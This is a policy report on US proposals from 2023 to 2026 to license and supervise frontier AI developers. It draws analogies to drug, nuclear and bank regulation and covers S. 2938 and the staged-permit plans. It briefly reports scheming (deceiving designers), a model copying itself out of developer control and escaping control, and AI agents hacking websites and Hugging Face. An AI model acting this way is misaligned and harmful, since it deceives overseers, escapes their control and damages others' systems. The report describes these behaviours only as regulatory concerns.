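# Licensing combined with continuing supervision: proposals for regulating frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

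## How drug approval, nuclear licensing and bank supervision work

Under licensing combined with continuing supervision, a company needs the government's permission before it takes some step, and officials keep watching the company after they grant it. Since 2023, legislators, academics, campaign groups and AI companies have proposed such rules for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute imposing them. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and the sponsors of several drafts are rewriting them.

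Most of the proposals draw on three American systems: the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of power reactors, and the supervision of banks by several federal agencies. They rarely adopt a whole system. One may use the permit and another the inspector who works inside the company. During 2026 all of these agencies have been rewriting their rules, mostly to decide faster or to intervene less, so "like the FDA" may mean something different in 2027 from what it meant to a drafter in 2023.

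### New drugs

American law forbids a company to ship a drug across state lines unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a marketing application for it. To test an unapproved drug on people, a company usually has to send it to doctors in many states, so it first needs an exemption from the ban, which it gets through an investigational new drug application (IND). Each later step in the approval process relaxes the ban a little more.

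The FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* lists what a company, known as the sponsor, must submit. The sponsor must provide animal studies good enough for a reviewer to judge whether the compound is reasonably safe for a first test in humans, and show that it can manufacture consistent batches. It must also supply detailed trial plans, the qualifications of the doctors who will run the trials, and commitments to get informed consent and to put the study before an ethics board. The sponsor then waits 30 calendar days while the agency checks that the trial would not expose people to unreasonable risk. If the reviewers raise no objection, the trial may start without a signed permit, so this step is much less demanding than the final approval.

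The agency can also stop a trial, before it begins or at any later point, with an order called a clinical hold. Under FDA procedures, reviewers first try to settle the problem with the sponsor unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The head of the review division, not the commissioner, typically issues the order, and can do so by telephone, with a written explanation to follow within 30 days.

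Trials normally run in three phases, so that more people are exposed to a drug only as evidence about it accumulates. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about doses and side effects. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients to look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to a few thousand patients.

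The sponsor then files its marketing application, with the trial data, the proposed label and the details of manufacture. It must show that the drug works through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the FDA took that phrase to mean at least two studies, the second to check that the first result was not due to chance. In February 2026 the commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one study would be the default. The change is smaller than it sounds, because roughly 60% of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved each year over the previous five years had already relied on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

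Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, explained in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that the agency used to want two studies unless a company could argue for one, and now wants one unless its reviewers call for a second. Deva Puranam, formerly of the drugmaker Viatris, objected in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that this could let outlier results pass as breakthroughs. Anyone who writes "FDA-style evidence" into an AI bill also has to choose a default, and the FDA's own is less settled than the phrase suggests.

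The FDA first takes 60 days to check that an application is complete enough to review. For a novel drug, its goals then allow ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. A drug is not automatically approved if its review runs late, whereas at the IND stage a trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. A pilot that the agency announced in July 2025 grants vouchers meant to shorten some reviews to one or two months. When The Scientist published *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, the FDA had granted 17 vouchers, which had led to three approvals and one rejection. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told the magazine that reviewers usually analyse a company's material from scratch, and that he could not see how they would do so in such a short time. A second pilot, which the FDA (2026) opened on 15 September,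 is meant to speed up trial applications. It pairs drugmakers with research institutions, according to Wu (2026), *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

The manufacturer still has duties after approval. It must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. The FDA can order further studies, require label changes and restrict how doctors prescribe the drug. Sometimes it accepts less evidence before approval and requires more afterwards. Under accelerated approval, a company can get approval by showing an effect on a stand-in measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. European Pharmaceutical Review reports a similar case. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review a seasonal flu vaccine from Moderna, saying that the trial's comparison group had not received the best available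 standard of care. A week later it agreed to a review, provided that Moderna ran another study in older adults as a post-marketing requirement.

Withdrawing a drug's approval is slow by design, because the agency must give notice and offer the company a hearing. A company that contests the withdrawal can keep selling the drug for a long time. Only the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, by finding that the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. In practice, manufacturers usually withdraw a drug themselves once the agency has made its view clear.

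### Nuclear power plants

A reactor needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before construction and again before operation. Almost all of today's American plants went through this two-step process, which the NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes.

To get a construction permit, the company submits a safety analysis report containing the design criteria, extensive data on the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check the report against the regulations, reviewing the geology, the surrounding population, planned discharges, emergency plans, and whether the applicant has the technical skill to operate a reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, gives the Commission its own view, and the staff also write an environmental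 impact statement. A board of one lawyer and two technical members then holds a public hearing, which outsiders can petition to join as full parties. To get an operating licence, the company files a second report on the final design and the operating and emergency procedures. A hearing takes place at that stage only if someone with an affected interest asks for one.

Under two-step licensing, a company can spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to operate it. The combined licence, which the NRC introduced in 1989, settles most issues before construction, including the criteria the finished plant must meet. The application contains essentially what an operating licence would need, plus the inspections, tests and analyses the company will carry out and the results that will count as a pass. The Commission authorises operation only after verifying that the company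 did the tests and met the criteria. The NRC gives public notice at least 180 days before the first fuel is loaded, and an opponent can get a hearing at that point only by showing that the plant does not or will not meet the criteria.

An applicant for a combined licence can also rely on approvals that it or a reactor vendor obtained earlier. The NRC will approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, and will certify a standard reactor design without tying it to a particular site. The agency does not reopen questions it settled at those stages when it considers the combined licence.

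A licence covers a plant as described in its safety analysis report, according to *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions* from GAIN, a US Department of Energy programme that helps nuclear companies deal with regulation. A change to the plant may therefore require a change to the licence. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, the operator may make a change without the NRC's approval if it does not alter the plant's technical specifications and passes a set of written tests, for example that it does not raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally. The operator keeps a record of that evaluation, which inspectors can read. Other changes require a licence amendment, which the NRC must approve in advance. The categories in National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) suggest that operators seek amendments on matters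 including fire protection, emergency planning, physical security and cybersecurity.

Outsiders can contest a licence amendment. New procedural rules sort disputes into tracks if the agency announces them on or after 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applications for new plants usually run on an 18-month schedule and licence amendments on a 12-month one, while the narrowest requests, such as certain small increases in power output, go faster.

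The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Every day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch them work. The agency also places resident inspectors at reactors under construction and at some fuel facilities, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* page, so supervision begins before a plant operates. Other inspectors visit through the year for specialist checks. In March 2026 NRC officials were proposing to cut total annual inspection hours by 40% while keeping the resident inspectors, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). One NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". If the agency thinks a plant is unsafe, it can modify, suspend or revoke the licence, and it can make the order effective immediately.

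Much of nuclear licensing is also changing. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, and limited the fees the agency can collect if it runs late, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). In March 2026 the Commission approved a third, voluntary route for commercial reactors. Applicants on this route propose their own measures of risk, and numerical estimates of accident probability become central to the safety case, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. In July the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described by Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

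### Banks

The main approval a bank needs is its charter, the government's permission to operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters national banks and then supervises them; the states charter the others. The founders apply with a business plan, the names of the proposed directors and managers, and evidence that they can raise enough capital. A bank that takes deposits from the public also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The largest difference from drug approval is that officials judge the firm and the people who will run it, and the bank does not need approval for each new loan afterwards.

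Examiners then keep inspecting the bank for as long as it exists. Federal law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year.

The examiners' main product is a rating called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality (roughly, whether borrowers will repay), management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when depositors want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets a score from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, and so does the bank as a whole. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the system. The overall score is a judgement rather than an average, and the agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had influenced it more than any other component. The bank's board and senior managers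 learn the scores, but these are confidential, so a bank generally cannot challenge them in public (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

Banks have complained mainly about the weight given to management. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the banking agencies agree common standards, issued a final revision of the CAMELS rating system that keeps the six components and ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt the revision. OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC does so, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

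When the council proposed the revision in May, it conceded in the Federal Register that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect the rating. It also cited research finding that the existing ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. But it thought that too much attention to paperwork could hide the risks that cause banks to fail, and it expected the costs to be modest. The dispute is over whether a supervisor should lower a firm's rating for poor controls before any loss has appeared. The same question will come up for an AI developer that has weak safeguards but has not yet had an accident.

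When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand that the bank fix it. Formal orders come next. An agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, and the FDIC's enforcement manual also covers cease-and-desist orders against individuals and orders to pay restitution. Since 2 November 2026, a joint OCC and FDIC rule has defined "unsafe or unsound" more narrowly. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. Faulty policies or documents alone are not enough, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026).

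All of that leaves supervisors a lot of discretion, and they can be slow to act. Prompt corrective action removes some of that discretion. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and each fall to a lower category brings fixed consequences. The first three ratios in the table compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, using progressively narrower definitions of capital. The leverage ratio leaves out the risk weights. The figures and most of the consequences come from the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022).

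| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No extra limits, if no order requires the bank to hold a specific level of capital |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on certain deposits that come through brokers |
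| Undercapitalised (any one ratio) | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% | Recovery plan, generally within 45 days; no dividends; limits on growth; prior approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised (any one ratio) | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% | Also a cap on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers |
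| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | | Also prior FDIC approval for any material transaction outside the usual course of business; closure |

The regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator for a critically undercapitalised bank, or to determine that another course would serve better. Closing a bank in this way ends its business, regardless of its charter.

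The FDIC can use its judgement to move a bank down a category, even if the bank's ratios are fine, when it finds the bank in an unsafe condition or when the bank has not corrected a poor rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. The bank normally gets at least 14 days to respond and can ask for a hearing, and the FDIC must decide within 60 days after the record closes. It cannot use this power to move a bank into the bottom category, which depends only on the ratios.

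### The terms, and five questions for every proposal

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Computation is easier to measure than capability, so bills usually identify these models by how much computation was used to train them. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, often 10^26 arithmetic operations. It triggers legal requirements much as a capital ratio does for a bank. However, a bank's capital directly measures how much it can lose before it fails, while training computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and therefore for the danger it poses.

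A licensing gate is a point that a developer may not lawfully pass without permission. It can come before training, internal use of the model, or release. Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can examine its records, staff and systems and require changes. A hybrid regime has at least one licensing gate and supervision that continues after it. By that definition, drug approval, nuclear licensing and bank supervision are all hybrids. Drug regulators do most of their work before a drug is sold, while bank examiners do most of theirs after a bank is chartered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does a great deal of work both before and after licensing, for a small number of very expensive facilities at fixed sites.

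The proposals in the following sections all have to answer the same five questions.

1. What needs permission? It could be an experiment, a product, a facility or a whole company, and a scheme that licenses the company may never look at a particular model.
2. On what evidence? Someone has to produce the evidence, someone has to check it, and the law has to say who wins when it is inconclusive.
3. Who watches afterwards? A duty to send in reports is a good deal weaker than an official with a desk on the site.
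4. What happens when the model changes? The NRC lets operators make minor changes themselves and keep a record, and the hard part is saying what counts as minor. (The FDA has a separate device for products that keep changing, the advance approval of a plan of modifications.)
5. How does the regulator withdraw permission? The speed matters, and so does the trigger, which can be a hearing, a number or one official's finding of imminent danger.

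Frontier AI is hard to match to any of the three because one model has many uses and its developer keeps changing it after any approval. A trial can show that a drug with one purpose is safe and effective, but no single trial can show this for a model with many uses. A model can also cause harm before release, while the company is training it, testing it or using it internally, so approval at the point of sale may come too late.

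## The Blumenthal and Hawley proposals in the US Senate, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that companies like his should need a licence for their most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Four months later the two senators published a one-page framework for such a licence. The bill they introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit to government testing but would not require a licence, leaving Congress to decide about licences later. As of early December 2026 neither chamber has passed it.

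### The hearing of May 2023

In his written statement, Altman asked the government to consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold, and testing before release, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) reported. In person he was more specific, proposing an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", according to an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts to audit companies' compliance.

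Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, came closer to describing a hybrid regime, suggesting a safety review like the FDA's before a system's wide release and an agency that would monitor it afterwards and could recall it. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, disagreed with Altman and Marcus. SecurityWeek reported that she asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

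Blumenthal's opening statement did not mention licences. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he began with duties to test systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He then turned to liability, and thought that holding companies responsible for the results of their decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all". Both ideas went into the framework, and by 2026 Hawley was putting most of his effort into liability.

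### The framework of September 2023

Licensing is the first of the framework's five headings. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The same licence would cover both, although they are very different businesses. A small firm can build a facial recognition system, and most of the danger lies in who uses it and on whom, while a model like GPT-4 has no single use.

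To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting adverse incidents. It would also have to register information about its models.

All four conditions concern how the company runs itself, which makes this licence more like a bank charter than a drug approval. The oversight body would check that a developer has a testing programme, but the framework does not require it to judge the test results for a particular model. This suits models that change every few months, because a new version goes through the same programme without needing a fresh licence. It also means that a developer could release a dangerous model and still meet all four conditions.

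The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that covers only applicants, whereas bank examiners return repeatedly. The senators probably wanted audits to continue after licensing, since a condition that a company must *maintain* makes little sense if nobody checks it later. They also wanted the body to work with other enforcers, and suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it.

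The licensing clause ends with a proposal to put the body's staff under strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit regulatory capture (officials coming to serve the industry they regulate) and the "revolving door" of people moving between the regulator and the companies. The senators did not propose any particular rule, such as a waiting period before an official may join a developer.

Under the second heading, liability, the oversight body could take action against a company whose model causes harm, and the people harmed could sue. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies. The remaining headings cover export controls on advanced models and chips, transparency, and protections for consumers and children. Under transparency, the oversight body would run a public database of models and significant incidents.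 In this respect the framework is closer to drug regulation, where the FDA publishes its reasons for approving a drug, than to bank supervision, where examiners keep their ratings secret.

The one-page framework left most of the hard choices to whoever drafted the statute. The first was the threshold for requiring a licence, because the framework's word "sophisticated" is not a legal test and GPT-4 is only an example. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported the proposal but wanted the legislation to set specific criteria for which systems need a licence, and the oversight body to adjust them over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said officials would need definitions of safety, responsibility and harm before they could license anyone appropriately.

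The framework also sets no standard of evidence. It requires developers to test before deployment but does not settle who designs the tests, which results should stop a release, or whether a release can go ahead if the results are unclear. Drug law does have a standard, "substantial evidence," though the FDA has changed how it interprets the phrase.

The proposals set no term for licences and include no rule for models that developers retrain after registering them. They also include no procedure for revoking a licence, although Altman had asked for the power to do so. Congress would have to choose between a slow hearing, as for drugs, and an immediate order, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue. Revocation would also do little about a model that its developer had already released for anyone to download.

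Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Other senators proposed staged permits in 2024, but Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce such a bill until September 2025.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

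Unlike the framework, the bill sets a numerical threshold, covering any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which normally requires both chambers and the president's signature. This protects developers from a department that wants to expand its reach. But the threshold will probably lag behind the technology, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. The drafters evidently saw this problem, since they ask the department to recommend rules that allow for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

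A "covered developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce, including by taking steps to begin a training run. So a company that heavily retrains another firm's model could have duties of its own. It is less clear whether the department could ask for a partly trained model, because an advanced system is defined as one that "was trained" above the threshold.

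Each covered developer must participate in the programme and give the department any material it requests to carry out the programme. That can include the underlying code, the training data, detailed information about the model's training and design, and its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Drug companies also give the FDA their manufacturing secrets, but the FDA works under long-standing confidentiality rules. S. 2938 provides for classified testing but has no clause on how the department must store or protect a developer's weights.

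The licensing requirement is weak. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with those two duties, but there is no pass mark. The department would have people as skilled as real attackers test the model, then give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The developer could release the model the next day, whatever the report contained. The FDA's 30-day review of a first human trial is stronger, because the agency can put the trial on hold.

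The bill does not define "participate", so a department that wanted more power might argue that a developer has not participated until the testing is complete, and then test slowly. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and no procedure for appealing. A developer would presumably go to court, where a judge would have to decide whether Congress meant to require cooperation or permission.

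"Deploy" means giving someone outside the developer access to the system, whether by selling it or publishing it openly. The restriction on deployment therefore doesn't cover internal use, and a company could use a new model for months before releasing it. The duty to participate isn't limited to deployed systems, so the department might still demand material on an unreleased model. The fine for breaking either duty, or for deploying without complying, is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

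The tests are meant to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by an adversary, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or run the system. It also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which is hard to detect by testing one model in a laboratory. The definition of loss of control is so broad that it would include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even because of an ordinary software bug. This breadth matters less than it would under a licence, because no release depends on the test results, but it would still make the department's figures harder for Congress to interpret.

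Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on what it had learned from the tests, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, whereas the 2023 proposal had called for licensing directly. It would also have to propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and advise on whether to create a new office or agency.

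The department would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, roughly a system that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might modify itself to escape control. The bill lists "potential nationalization" among these options. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that the department could nationalise any technology it judged dangerous enough, and that fewer people would then try to advance the frontier. That misreads the bill, which only calls for proposals. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could seize a company. Even so, a company might be less willing to invest if the government were officially studying whether to take it over.

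The bill omits much of the framework besides the licence. It assigns testing to a cabinet department instead of an independent regulator, and it drops facial recognition. It has no conflict-of-interest rules, no private right to sue, and no duty on developers to run a risk management programme or report incidents. But it is specific enough for officials to begin carrying it out, with a numerical threshold, a list of materials and a penalty.

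### From testing to liability in 2026

The tracking site BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Part of it may have been reused in a long draft bill posted by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. One title of that draft has the same three main section headings as S. 2938, from the definitions to the evaluation programme. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sat on the subcommittee that heard Altman testify in 2023.

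In September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley pressed congressional leaders for a vote. AI agents had been hacking into public websites, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about their companies' products. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the November election, and President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

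Ted Cruz, chairman of the bill's own committee, Commerce, was also discussing a competing measure with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators also considered letting the government block unsafe models, the subject of Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

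On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agent attacks in a different subcommittee. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation the previous Friday (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal also dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before, saying that a company could simply stop being morally bound. Hawley mostly talked about a different bill. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that makes a product recklessly should pay for the damage.

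Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced that bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, the next day. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal anti-hacking law. Someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. So would a developer who knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Penalties would be both criminal and civil, and federal and state attorneys general could go to court to block offenders.

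Hawley and Durbin had already sponsored the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

Liability requires no threshold, new agency or prior approval. It deters companies with the prospect of paying damages, so it does least to prevent harms too large for a company to pay for. The Hawley and Murphy proposal also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that gave useful advice on making a pathogen. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, warned at the September hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for developers, which would not depend on fault. Contracts further complicate liability. Dickinson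 Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that one major provider's commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The two bills would work better together than separately. A developer that faces prosecution for what it knows about its agent has some reason not to investigate it closely. The phrase "had reason to know" weakens that incentive, but prosecutors would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have found. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would have tested the agent and given the developer a written report, so the developer would find it difficult to claim ignorance.

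Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most legislation needs 60 votes there, so they will still need support from Republicans like Hawley. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in early December on which ideas would reach a final bill.

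### The case against a licence

Most of the objections date from the first weeks after Altman's testimony. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that his proposal was not ready for Congress to act on. The most common worry was about competition. A licence costs roughly the same to obtain whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. The company must pay for lawyers, compliance staff and repeated tests, and its product earns nothing while the regulator is deciding. OpenAI could afford this, but a start-up might run out of money before it got a licence. Established companies would then face fewer rivals, and customers would have less choice and probably higher prices. Licensing is harder still for openly published models, since their developers cannot easily monitor or report on what happens to copies on other people's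 computers.

Altman answered that oversight should fall on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, GeekWire reported. This is a good reply if the threshold is high enough. A company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations can also pay to take part in a testing programme, so the entry-barrier objection has little force against S. 2938 today. It will gain some force as computing gets cheaper and more companies pass the threshold, which only Congress can raise. Smaller firms that modify or own a large model could also come under the bill. The objection was much stronger against the 2023 framework, which set no threshold and would also have licensed facial recognition companies.

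Critics also worried about who would write the rules. Companies that apply for a licence usually expect to get one, and regulators with few experts of their own tend to rely on the firms they oversee. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would help with officials who hope for a job at a developer, but not with a regulator that can understand a model only by asking its developer.

In May 2025 Altman told senators that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). This shift would be odd if he had wanted a licence only to keep competitors out, since OpenAI was by then larger and better able to comply. Companies may simply ask for regulation when senators are worried and warn against it when they are not. Either way, his 2023 endorsement is a weak argument for or against the policy. Hawley has remained distrustful of the industry. He told the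 September 2026 hearing "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption for AI companies, to more collusion and to letting them write the regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

A harder objection is that no agency would know when to grant a license. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) doubted that the government could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Their reasons included the lack of agreed technical standards for a trustworthy model and uncertainty about which part of government should enforce them. They also argued that the aims of AI regulation conflict, and that the conflicts become visible only when someone writes a concrete rule. For example, strict tests may make models safer but leave fewer companies to build them.

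S. 2938 is a fairly direct reply to the essay, whether or not it was meant as one. Officials would test models and learn which measurements are meaningful before recommending a licence. The Department of Energy is a defensible place to do this because its national laboratories have large computers and long experience of secret work. However, the government's AI safety researchers are in the Commerce Department, so the Department of Energy would have to borrow them or duplicate their work. The plan is also due within 360 days, which is not long to develop a science of evaluation and draft a permanent law from the results.

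Montgomery objected that Congress should regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone. This appeals to people who think a general-purpose model is no more dangerous in itself than a general-purpose computer. The July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face weakens the objection, because the OpenAI agents that carried it out relied mainly on a research model that the company had never released, so no customer had put it to a high-risk use. The attack also counts against S. 2938, whose bar on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer.

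Several Republicans at the September hearing raised China, and Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both argued that the United States must not fall behind. How far a rule would set back American developers depends on how long it delays a release, and S. 2938 has no fixed waiting period. Their argument would apply much more strongly to a licence with a ten-month review, like the FDA's standard one.

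## The staged permits proposed in 2024

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and four senators published plans, a week apart, that would involve the government at several stages of a frontier model's development and release, starting with the assembly of the chips. CAIP, an advocacy group that lobbied in Washington on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote a complete model bill. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote a two-page framework and turned it into a bill in December. Both plans resemble nuclear licensing more than drug approval or bank supervision, because officials would step in before the hazard exists.

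### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies "lack the right incentives" to fully address the risk and that the government must be able to intervene rapidly in an emergency. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer within the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had no rule this concrete, but this rule would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

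In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill clause by clause. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system that used fewer than 10^24 operations in its final training run starts in the lowest tier, where its developer has no duties. Above that figure, the developer must register the training plan, including its maximum computation and location, and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer must report it and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern and needs permits. Systems at or very near the frontier also count as high-concern and need permits, whatever their scores.

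Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. It is a hundredth of the figure in the Senate bills, but crossing it would bring only registration and testing, so the benchmarks matter more. As scores rise, ordinary models could meet them within a year or two. The agency would have to review its thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have no duty to relax any that had become unnecessary.

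The agency would have 12 months to define a still higher tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to write the rules for deploying such systems. It would have to consider whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system was robustly aligned (would reliably behave as intended) and whether the system was inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz doubted that any system this capable could pass with present methods. If he is right, the tier would be a ban in practice, and the bill lets the agency decide which systems it covers.

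High-concern systems need four separate permits.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would score | When the developer must reapply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of chips | Customer checks; protection against hacking and physical theft | It substantially changes or adds to the hardware |
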